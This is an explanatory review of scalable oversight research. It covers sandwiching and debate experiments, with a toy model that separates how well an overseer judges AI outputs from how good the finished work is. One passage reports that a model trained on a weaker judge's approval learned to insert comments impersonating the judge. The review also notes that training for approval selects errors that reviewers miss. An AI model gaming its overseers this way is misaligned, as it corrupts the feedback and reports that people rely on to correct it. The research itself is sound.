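# Grading the finished work or the overseer's verdicts in experiments on AI oversight

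## What do the two kinds of oversight experiment measure?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably do, or check, without help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions with different emphases. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as how to make effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, wrote of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task calls for, which shifts the concern from scarce human attention to scarce human competence.

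Researchers test proposed oversight methods by having someone who lacks an expertise work with a model that has at least some of it, usually under a procedure meant to help. They then compare a result with a reference they trust. Some experiments grade the answer, program or document that the person and the model end up with, while others grade the person's assessment of what the model produced.

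### Why human judgments matter in training

Much of the interest in people's assessments comes from how developers train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in its title, known as RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences among its answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards highly rated answers.

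The people in this scheme judge only a sample, and the reward model extends their judgments, including their mistakes, to everything else. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training pushes the model towards confident wrong answers. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger system.

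RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for domains where a program can check the answer and no human rater is needed. Anthropic still uses preference data, which its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists among the text used in training. For many tasks, no program can check the answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of their examples is working out what a body of experiments implies about a model's safety. Human approval does not show that work on such tasks is correct, and training for approval concentrates the surviving errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They suggest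 that developers either train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or use scalable oversight to get a better training signal on the hard ones.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is so far no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, so it matters a good deal what they grade.

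### Sandwiching

A method for supervising systems that outperform everyone is awkward to test, since nobody is left who can say whether the supervision worked. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way round this. Pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, and have the weaker group supervise it. She called the arrangement sandwiching. (*Confirmation bias* traces an earlier form of the idea to Irving and Askell in 2019.)

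Bowman and colleagues describe three roles. The non-expert understands the task and wants it done well, but lacks some skill or knowledge needed to do it, or to supervise a model doing it, without help. The model has most or all of the necessary skill but does not reliably apply it. The expert could supervise the model properly, but takes part only at the end of each cycle, to evaluate how well the non-expert did. Until then the non-expert may not use any input from experts, including anything they have already written. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* wanted experts, and any data from them, kept entirely out of training, and Cotra agreed that she should have stressed this more. The rule deliberately makes the experiment harder than the practical problem of getting a good result today, in order to imitate a future in which there is no expert to ask.

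*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who can't program supervise a coding model. The user starts with a request of about a sentence for a website they have in mind, such as a recipe-sharing platform. An AI system then works through the project piece by piece, asking mostly questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options, or by saying "don't know" or "don't care". From the answers, the system writes a product requirements document, which sets out what the software must do and which a coding model can use to build the site. The researchers graded this document rather than the code because reviewing a whole codebase takes experts a lot of time, and because programming bugs would get mixed up with misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

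To have something to grade against, they constructed a detailed set of requirements from each of a number of real websites and treated it as what the user wanted all along. They split it into $m$ separate requirements $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and scored the finished document $D$ by the share it satisfied:

$$\text{score}(D) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \text{ satisfied in } D\,]$$

In the large runs, other models took both human roles. One played the non-expert, after a check against real users, and another did the grading. Researchers often substitute models this way because human participants are slow and expensive, so "overseer" can mean either the person who supervises the stronger model in an experiment or a model standing in for that person.

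The formula uses only the document. The user's answers affect the score by shaping the document, but the score doesn't measure whether the user could have told from the finished text which requirements it missed.

### Two targets in one proposal

Cotra's general proposal is that researchers find out how to help the less capable group "reproduce the judgments" of the more capable one, but her examples are about performance. In the coding example, researchers first fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) to write short functions, using demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers. They then try to match that model's performance with a process that people who cannot code could carry out. She gives parallel examples for long answers in economics or physics, and for translation supervised by people who barely know one of the two languages.

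Researchers can test whether non-experts reproduce experts' judgments by giving both groups the same outputs and comparing their verdicts. Testing whether performance matches requires training one model under each group and comparing the models' work. Cotra had a good reason not to separate these questions, since in her scheme the judgments are the training signal and improving them is the way to get a better model. She expects non-experts to need help mostly with judging. Models could explain technical terms or find and summarise relevant papers, a problem could be split among many people, and researchers could learn to separate workers' good judgments from their noise.

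Still, the link between the overseer's verdicts and the finished work is an assumption about training that could fail in either direction. A model that already writes decent code may need only slight correction, in which case mediocre feedback would be enough. Or non-experts may agree with experts on typical outputs but disagree on exactly those that training goes on to favour. The second possibility is close to Bowkis and colleagues' worry about errors that are selected because they get past reviewers.

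Readers of the proposal also moved between the two targets. One commenter under Cotra's post suggested a simpler test of progress, whether a tool lets people supervise better than they could without it, and explained this as "accomplishing more on the task". The two are the same only if nothing but supervision affects what gets accomplished. Another commenter compared the non-expert to a business owner who knows what the business needs and draws up a contract with a lawyer, who knows the law. The pair succeed if their contract is as good as one by an owner who is also a legal expert, though the commenter expected that they usually would not. This version involves no training, and it judges the finished contract, so the owner's ability to spot a bad clause counts only to the extent that it changes the contract.

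### How the team's answer became the thing to grade

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experiment that researchers could run with the models of 2022. Their full design has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model over repeated rounds until they are convinced that it performs satisfactorily. The experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and start again. They want a technique that would let people succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them afterwards. Although the experts grade the model's behaviour, the non-experts' judgment is still central, because they decide when to stop and can be convinced too early.

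The experiment that they actually ran relaxed this design in two ways.

Participants could talk to a chat assistant that Anthropic had already fine-tuned, but they could not inspect it or train it further. Their goal therefore became to get the best performance they could on the task through conversation alone.

The tasks were multiple-choice questions with a stored answer key, so the experiment didn't need experts to evaluate anything at test time. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialised knowledge, and the other from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, which forced them to rely on the assistant. Participants could question the assistant however they liked, and then chose one of four options and stated their confidence.

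Each change is sensible alone, but together they determined what the experiment could measure. The model was fixed, so there was no newly trained model to evaluate, and the answer key let the researchers score little besides a chosen option. They therefore scored the option the participant submitted, which is the answer of the human–model team. A participant who caught the assistant in a contradiction would get the same score as one who believed every word it produced, provided they chose the same option. The confidence ratings are closer to a judgment, but they concern the participant's own answer and not any particular output of the model.

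Bowman and colleagues were open about the cost. They accepted that the relaxations narrow the conclusions one can draw, and expected researchers to remove them once it became clearer which techniques show promise. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, so that participants could learn which strategies worked. By their own account this took away one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is recognising when a method has become reliable enough to deploy. Their defence of the fixed model is that if people can reliably and confidently get the behaviour they want from it, that already solves the problem for some purposes, and that the team's outputs could probably serve later to train the model. (What the teams scored, and how much of it was due to oversight, is a matter for a later section.)

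Sandwiching already had two framings by the time Bowman and colleagues published this experiment. In the simpler one, researchers look for a protocol that lets a non-expert do as well as possible on the task by using or training the assistant. In the fuller one, which is closer to Cotra's, the non-expert has to train the assistant, an expert then runs the same protocol, and the researchers check that the results match. Whether the non-expert trains the assistant or only uses it affects what the grade measures. If she trains it, she affects the graded work only through her feedback. If she uses it, she can also do part of the task herself, including editing the text in free-form work, and the grade then measures her own work as well as her oversight.

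### Final artifact and verdict

The final artifact is the answer, program or document that the person and the model end up with, including any edits. A verdict is the overseer's assessment of the model's unedited output. It may be a label of "sound" or "flawed", a score, or a list of errors.

Suppose a model summarises a report on a medical trial. The report gives a 13 percent fall in hospital admissions, and the summary has 30 percent. The overseer can do one of four things:

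- She approves the summary. Her verdict is "sound", which is wrong, and the final artifact is the model's text with the error in it.
- She rejects it. Her verdict is "flawed", which is right. Whether there is any final artifact depends on what the experimenters have arranged to happen next, such as a second attempt by the model.
- She changes 30 to 13. Her verdict is again right, and it even locates the error. The final artifact is a correct summary. A change of this kind, meant to correct a flaw in the model's output, is a repair.
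- She throws the draft away and writes her own summary from the report. The final artifact is entirely her work. Her verdict is anyone's guess unless the experimenters asked for it first, because she may have noticed the wrong figure or may simply have disliked the prose.

The artifact score measures the quality of the final artifact against a reference such as test cases or expert grades. The verdict score measures how well the overseer's verdicts match a reference assessment of the same outputs. For the summary, an artifact score requires an expert to grade the final text, while a verdict score requires an expert to assess the model's draft.

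Zhou and colleagues' requirements document is a final artifact, and their formula is an artifact score. Debate experiments usually grade verdicts instead. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between them but has no text to improve. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) review five earlier debate studies, find that all five measured the judge's accuracy, and criticise that choice of metric.

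Other experiments collect data for both scores. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that didn't show. The researchers knew which kind each output was, so they could examine both whether participants noticed the hidden defects and how the tasks turned out. They also recorded where participants looked, what they did on screen and how confident they were.

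An experiment could also measure a third outcome, the quality of the model after training on the overseer's feedback. Cotra would measure this by comparing, for example, a stock-picking model trained by assisted analysts with one trained by assisted ordinary people.

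## When do the two scores agree, and when do they come apart?

When a task has only two possible answers, an overseer who rejects the AI's answer has chosen the other one. On other tasks, she may repair the output, make it worse or replace it. A toy model, built for this comparison and run on invented numbers, illustrates how much this difference matters.

### Five quantities

Suppose every output is either sound or flawed, and let $p$ be the share that is sound. This share is also the model-alone baseline, the score the outputs would get if nobody reviewed or changed them. The overseer reads each output and either accepts it or flags it as flawed. Her hit rate $h$ is the share of flawed outputs that she flags, and her false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of sound outputs that she flags.

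Her verdict is right when she accepts a sound output, which happens in a share $p(1-f)$ of all cases, and when she flags a flawed one, which happens in a share $(1-p)h$. The verdict score is the sum:

$$V = p(1-f) + (1-p)h$$

She then edits what she flagged and leaves the rest alone. Let $r$ be the chance that her edit turns a flagged flawed output into a sound one, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a flagged output that was sound to begin with. The final artifact can be sound because she accepted a sound output, $p(1-f)$, because she flagged a sound output but did no harm to it, $pf(1-b)$, or because she flagged a flawed output and repaired it, $(1-p)hr$. The first two terms combine to $p(1-fb)$, so the artifact score is

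$$A = p(1-fb) + (1-p)hr$$

Flawed outputs that she accepts stay flawed and count against both scores.

Subtracting $p$ from $A$ gives what the overseer adds to the model's unaided work, $(1-p)hr - pfb$. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses an expression of the same form for language models that revise their own answers when their confidence is low. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), an earlier paper on self-correction, uses a coarser split into how often right answers stay right ($1-fb$ in the present notation) and how often wrong ones become right ($hr$). A reviewer who notices most flaws but fixes few of them can have the same $hr$ as one who notices few but fixes nearly all of those.

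### Two options, one number

On a two-option question with exactly one right answer, the overseer has nothing to edit. If she rejects the model's answer, she thereby selects the other one. When the model was wrong, the other answer is right, so $r = 1$. When the model was right, the other answer is wrong, so $b = 1$. Putting both into the formula for $A$ gives

$$A = p(1-f) + (1-p)h = V$$

The equality holds for each question, not just on average, because a verdict is right exactly when the final answer is right.

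Most debate experiments have this form. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a large early experiment on nine question sets covering reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. For questions with more than two options, they kept the right answer and one random wrong answer. A strong model played both debaters, and an equally strong or weaker model judged. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, and gave mixed results otherwise. Each of these accuracy figures is both a verdict score and an artifact score.

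The two scores also agree in a recent experiment with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, first on their own and again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. After consultancy, it did not rise (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after). The 57.6 percent measures both how often judges identified the false statement and how often they ended up with the true one, and further analysis of their choices would not separate the two.

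Better judging and better finished work have to go together on two-option questions, so a gain in a two-option debate doesn't show whether they go together elsewhere. Charlie Steiner made a related complaint in a comment on a post in which Bowman proposed using weaker models in place of the non-experts in sandwiching. He wrote that debate is aimed at multiple-choice questions rather than "essay questions", and so avoids some of what makes the problem interesting. He was interested in how to get information about the person's goals into the AI system, so that it writes the text the person actually wants. A person choosing between two prepared answers has little chance to give the system that information.

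His complaint applies more to the usual experiments than to debate itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model write a program or solve an abstract grid puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The solution was free-form, though the verdict still had only two values. On three of five pairings of models, the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower under debate than under consultancy, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected stayed roughly flat, so $h$ rose with little change in $f$. On the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

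But rejecting a program does not produce a working one. Nobody repaired anything in this experiment, so $r = b = 0$ in the model, and the artifact score would have stayed at $p$ however well the judge did. Elasky and colleagues accordingly describe their subject as labelling answers for reward rather than recovering the right answer. Without the two-option question, debate produces a verdict score but no artifact score.

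### Four options, then free-form work

The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment chose among four options. A participant who correctly rejects the assistant's answer has three options left, and if she guesses among them, she picks the right one a third of the time. So $r$ is 1/3 for someone who guesses and approaches 1 for someone who knows the subject. Rejecting a right answer still leaves only wrong ones, so $b$ remains 1.

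Suppose an overseer has $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, and the model is right 60 percent of the time. On two-option questions, she scores 0.90 on both measures. On four-option questions, if she guesses among the other three options after rejecting the model's answer, her verdict score is still 0.90 but her artifact score drops to 0.66. As long as she must choose a different answer after a rejection, her artifact score on multiple-choice questions can be lower than her verdict score but never higher.

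The condition about switching matters because a model that reconsiders an answer may well return to it. Chen and colleagues put the damage rate on a question with $K$ options at no more than about $(K-1)/K$, which is below 1, under random wrong changes. Their revisions begin with doubt about an answer rather than rejection of it, so the model can keep its first choice. A person who flags an answer and then decides to keep it would lower $b$ in the same way.

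They also put the damage rate $b$ near 1 for open-ended tasks, where a low rate seems more likely. A rate near 1 makes sense for an arithmetic problem with one right number, because almost any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. But a summary or a program has many acceptable versions. An editor who wrongly distrusts a good summary may rewrite every sentence and still end up with a good summary, in which case $b$ is close to zero. Repair is also harder in open-ended tasks, because the overseer has no short list of options that includes the right answer. A free-form task can therefore have almost any combination of $r$ and $b$, and how well the overseer judges doesn't determine which.

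Subtracting one score from the other shows what the gap consists of:

$$A - V = pf(1-b) - (1-p)h(1-r)$$

The first term counts sound outputs that the overseer wrongly flagged but did not spoil. The second counts flawed outputs that she rightly flagged but failed to repair. Every other output counts the same way in both scores. If the two terms are equal, the totals match even though the scores differ on particular outputs, so matching totals on free-form work do not show that the scores measure the same thing.

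### A checker who cannot repair and an expert who rewrites

Keep $p$ at 0.6 and consider someone who is good at spotting flaws but bad at fixing them. She might be a reader who can tell that a proof has a gap but cannot fill it. Let $h = 0.9$ and $f = r = b = 0.1$:

$$V = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.90$$
$$A = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.09 = 0.63$$

The overseer's verdicts are right nine times in ten, but the finished work scores barely above the 0.60 it would have scored without her. If a study graded only the finished work, she would appear to contribute almost nothing. Her verdicts might still be very valuable for training.

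Now take an expert who discards every draft and writes her own version. Counting each discarded draft as flagged, $h = f = 1$. Suppose that her version is sound 80 percent of the time where the model's draft was flawed ($r = 0.8$) and 90 percent of the time where the draft was sound ($b = 0.1$), perhaps because the model fails more often on harder tasks:

$$V = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.40$$
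$$A = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.86$$

She produces much better work than the checker does. But as a judge of the model's drafts, she scores below the 0.60 that someone would get by accepting all of them. Her rejections would give a training process no information about which drafts were good.

The two scores can also move in opposite directions for a single overseer. Imagine one who repairs well ($r = 0.8$, $b = 0.1$) and starts with $h = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$. Her manager tells her to fix anything she has doubts about, so she flags more of everything, and $h$ rises to 0.7 and $f$ to 0.4. Her verdict score falls from 0.74 to 0.64, while her artifact score rises from 0.75 to 0.80. A false alarm loses her a full point on the verdict score but only a tenth of a point, on average, on the artifact score, because she rarely spoils what she needlessly edits. The manager's advice is therefore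 good for someone producing documents but bad for someone collecting labels.

Noticing and repairing do come apart in practice, at least in some teams. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which logged separately who introduced, noticed and fixed each error, the human member of a mostly AI team caught errors but rarely made the fix. (How far the two abilities differ when researchers measure both is the subject of a later section.)

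### A better model raises both scores

An overseer who accepts everything has $h = f = 0$, so both formulas reduce to $p$. If a model whose outputs are sound 90 percent of the time replaces hers, both scores rise from 0.60 to 0.90, even though she still accepts everything. Her behavior is deference, which means accepting a model's output without an independent reason to think it right.

| Overseer | $p$ | $h$ | $f$ | $r$ | $b$ | $V$ | $A$ |
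|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good checker, poor at repair | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Poor checker, good at repair | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Expert who rewrites everything | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Accepts everything | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accepts everything from a better model | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.90 |

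A verdict score of 0.90 can therefore come from a skilled checker or from one who has never flagged anything. Switching from artifact scores to verdict scores does not solve this problem, because $V$ depends on $p$ too. Reporting $h$ and $f$ separately solves it.

The same difficulty arises in research on how people use AI advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 studies that measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and point out that users of an accurate system can perform well merely by complying with it. The field's terms closely match the model. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, which happens at the rate $1-h$, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice, which happens at the rate $f$.

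*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that fixed the accuracy of the AI advice at 75 percent and varied how much detail and explanation came with it. The share of cases in which participants either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8 percent with the plainest presentation to 66.9 percent with the fullest. Analyzing the two kinds of case separately showed that this rise came mostly from participants agreeing with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, rather than from better judgment. Participants who agreed every time would have scored 75 percent.

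In the 2024 debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues also ran versions in which the strong model chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88 percent of the questions with an article, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of those with images. These figures are values of $p$. The researchers also split the judge's accuracy by whether the choice was right, which effectively gives $h$ and $f$. In consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In debate, it caught wrong choices far more often but also rejected somewhat more right ones. Yet on the questions with an article, consultancy had the higher overall accuracy, even though the judge let more errors through. This is because, with $p$ at 0.88, one extra percentage point of false alarms cancels a gain of about seven points in the hit rate.

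Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions on uncertain evidence, offers a way to combine $h$ and $f$ without involving $p$. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who check AI outputs for errors and unfairness. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, from response bias, which is how readily she reports a flaw given the same evidence. The standard measure of sensitivity is

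$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An overseer with $h = 0.84$ and $f = 0.16$ and a more reluctant one with $h = 0.50$ and $f = 0.02$ both have a $d'$ of about 2. When 60 percent of outputs are sound, the first has the higher verdict score, 0.84 against 0.79. When 90 percent are sound, the reluctant one is ahead, 0.93 against 0.84. The ranking has flipped although neither person has changed. The measure does assume that the evidence for flawed and for sound outputs follows normal curves of equal spread, which nobody should take for granted with long documents, so it is safer to publish the two rates alongside it.

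An overseer's hit and false-alarm rates also depend on what the model's errors look like, and training can change that. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's approval as the reward. They tracked approval, the accuracy of the solutions and the quality of the judge's verdicts separately. Without a critic, approval kept rising while accuracy and verdict quality both declined. Among other things, the trained model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. When they trained it against a critic, verdict quality held up for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. The judge was the same throughout, so rates measured on one model's outputs may be a poor guide to how the same overseer would do with its successor.

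### Where the model is too simple

Few documents are simply sound or flawed. A summary with one wrong figure in twelve is mostly good, and whether it counts as flawed depends on where the experimenters draw the line. An edit that takes a report from poor to fair without crossing that line adds nothing to $r$. The artifact score can easily reflect such differences, since graders can award partial marks, as Zhou and colleagues did by counting the requirements that a document satisfied. Verdicts are harder to score by degree. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, use a scale from 0 to 1 to rate how far an event is a signal and how far the response treats it as one. In their example from air traffic control, the rules define a conflict by a fixed separation between aircraft, but a controller may reasonably start worrying earlier in busy airspace. A single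 judgment can then be partly a hit and partly a false alarm, as when an overseer treats a small error as a disaster. Someone still has to decide how flawed each output is, which is much harder for an essay than measuring the distance between two aircraft.

The model also assumes that an overseer edits only what she has flagged. Real editors also change wording out of habit or taste, and may remove an error without noticing it. An experimenter who counts every edit as a flag will therefore overstate both $h$ and $f$. For example, the rewriting expert's verdict score of 0.40 comes from counting each discarded draft as a rejection, but she may discard drafts just because she finds writing quicker than reviewing.

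A single edit can fix one error and introduce another. Suppose the overseer of the medical summary in the earlier example corrects the reported fall in hospital admissions from 30 percent to 13 percent, but changes "admissions" to "deaths" while rewording the sentence. The model counts this edit as a failed repair. A count of errors would show one removed and one added, which is more informative about the overseer, although a reader of the summary is no better off. An overseer could also get credit for a repair when she has only put the answer where the grader looks for it. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in models revising their own answers. On tasks where the grading program could not read many of the first answers, changes in readability affected the scores more than changes in the answers themselves did.

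Finally, it may be unclear which text a verdict is about. Suppose the overseer corrects the 30 to 13, introduces no new errors, and then ticks "accurate" on the experimenters' form. If she means the summary as it now stands, she is right. But if the experimenters compare her tick with an expert's assessment of the original draft, they will record that she missed an error she had found and fixed. They can avoid this ambiguity by recording her verdict before she can edit anything.

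## When the team's answer improves, how much of the gain is oversight?

In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, participants did much better with the chat assistant than without it, and also better than the assistant did alone. But the researchers scored only the option each participant chose, so the result doesn't show where the improvement came from. A team can do better than both of its members without either checking the other if each knows things the other doesn't.

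### What the 2022 teams scored

The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that made frequent mistakes. Participants first answered 100 questions with its help and then a different 100 alone, so any benefit from practice favoured the unaided condition. The interface did not pass the question on to the assistant, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could also reset the conversation and ask again to see whether they got the same answer.

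In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four, with 84 percent on MMLU (the exam questions) and 89 percent on QuALITY (the stories with a five-minute limit). Sandwiching needs overseers who know less than the model, and these two beat its best score, so Bowman and colleagues dropped them. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63 and 57 percent. Without them, the percentages of correct answers were:

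| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people alone, pooled | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Four people with model, pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the "best prompting" row, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times for each question, and a second model picked the best attempt as the basis for the answer. On MMLU, the researchers also gave the first model five solved examples. The pooled rows come from a vote in which more confident answers counted more.

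The team's advantage depends a good deal on how hard the researchers try to get good answers out of the model alone. The teams scored about 18 points higher than the model on both tasks when it was asked directly, but only about 10 points higher than the better-prompted model. So nearly half of the apparent gain might come from better prompting. Participants found it helpful to ask the assistant for its reasoning step by step, but a person can do that without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

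Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which could have inflated the assisted scores. The effect seems small, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7 points from the first half of the assisted questions to the second.

The participants' notes do describe checking the assistant's answers. On MMLU, some participants asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and looked for inconsistencies. They came to trust the assistant on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up. The quotation is the better check because the reader can confirm it without trusting the assistant.

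We can't tell from the notes how often a check changed an answer. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims and express high confidence in wrong answers. For 84 of the MMLU questions, the pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, but only 81 percent of those answers were right.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation bias* reports a reanalysis of the transcripts from this experiment. On MMLU, participants whose final answer was right had sent the assistant an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those whose final answer was wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants had sent no messages, and lower when they had reset the conversation at least once. The same pattern appeared in data from a replication with a stronger model, where the averages were 3.61 and 5.80 messages. On QuALITY, the number of messages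 made no difference in either dataset.

The proposed explanation is that participants answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy would beat both the person and the model working alone, even if the person couldn't evaluate what the model writes.

The message counts fit this explanation but don't establish it. People take longer on hard questions and get them wrong more often under almost any strategy, including careful cross-examination. Even when participants were right, they sent more than four messages on average, which is a lot if they only wanted an answer to copy. The clearest support is that participants were highly accurate when they sent no messages, since the assistant can't have contributed to those answers.

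A rough calculation, which comes from neither paper, gives an idea of how much the strategy could explain. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Her unaided accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/4$. Setting this equal to the 57.2 percent observed on MMLU gives a $k$ of about 0.43. If she now defers to the model on everything she doesn't know, and the model is right on a share $m$ of those questions, the team's accuracy is

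$$T = k + (1-k)m = 0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

The predicted score on MMLU is 75.6 percent, and the teams scored 75.4. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives a $k$ of about 0.31 and a predicted score of 72 percent, below the observed 76.8. On these figures, knowing and deferring could account for the entire gain on MMLU and most of the gain on QuALITY.

The close match on MMLU is partly luck. Each team score has a standard error of roughly two to four points, and the calculation rests on an assumption of independence, namely that the model is as accurate on the questions the person doesn't know as on those she does. It also assumes that she always recognises which ones she knows. If the questions that people find easy are also easy for the model, the model will do worse than its average on what is left. Writing $a$ for its accuracy on the questions the person knows, and $m$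 now for its accuracy over all of them, the formula becomes

$$T = k + m - ka$$

If $a$ is 0.70 instead of 0.572, the prediction for MMLU falls to about 70 percent, which leaves five points unexplained. But if participants could get the model to perform as well as it did with the best prompting, the predictions rise to about 80 percent on MMLU and 77 percent on QuALITY. The MMLU teams would then have done worse than people who deferred to the model whenever they were unsure.

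For QuALITY, one assumption in the calculation probably overstates how well deference would work. Nobody knows the answers to questions about a story they haven't read, so $k$ stands for what a person can find in five minutes of skimming. A participant who spends some of that time chatting has less time to skim. If her $k$ drops from 0.31 to 0.20, the prediction falls to about 67 percent. *Confirmation bias* also argues that the strategy would not have been useful on this task. The gain on QuALITY is better evidence of oversight, and the habit of looking up quotations is a plausible explanation for it.

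The pooled scores suggest the same conclusion. People who copy from the same assistant make the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove. On MMLU, pooling four people's answers added 8.8 points when they worked alone but only 2.6 when they had the assistant. On QuALITY, it added 1.4 points without the assistant and 9.2 with it. This pattern fits participants relying on the assistant for MMLU's exam questions but working out their own answers about QuALITY's stories. It is weak evidence, though, with only four people and 100 questions per condition.

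The formula also shows why the distinction matters more as models improve. The team's advantage over the model alone is $k(1-a)$, the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. With $k$ at 0.43, the advantage is about 18 points if the model is right 57.2 percent of the time, and about 2 points if it is right 95 percent of the time. The person's knowledge is the same in both cases, but she can contribute less to the better model unless she can find errors on questions she could not have answered herself.

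### When people know few of the answers

*Confirmation bias* then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. The researchers recruited 192 people through the survey platform Prolific and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first estimate, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and gave a final estimate. The researchers had already asked the model each question directly, and its answers were right on exactly three of each participant's four questions.

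The instructions included techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended, such as resetting the conversation and asking about specific facts. Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the chat to 71 percent after it, but the model's guesses were right 75 percent of the time, and the difference was statistically significant. Participants would have done better on average by always accepting the model's guess.

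Perfect use of the answer-or-defer strategy would have done better still. On two-option questions, an unaided accuracy of 55 percent implies a $k$ of 0.10, and deferring to the model on the rest would give an accuracy of 77.5 percent. Participants evidently couldn't tell which answers they knew. Even when they called their first estimate better than a guess, they were right only 60 percent of the time, so overruling a model that is right 75 percent of the time would usually be a mistake.

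Because the questions had two options, each final answer is also a verdict on the model's guess, and the published figures are enough to estimate hit and false-alarm rates. The guess was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and participants answered correctly in 72 of them, a hit rate of 37.5 percent. Overall accuracy was 71 percent, so they must have rejected about 18 percent of the right guesses. They could therefore tell right guesses from wrong ones to some extent. But there were three right guesses for every wrong one, so false alarms lowered accuracy by about 13 points, while hits raised it by only 9.

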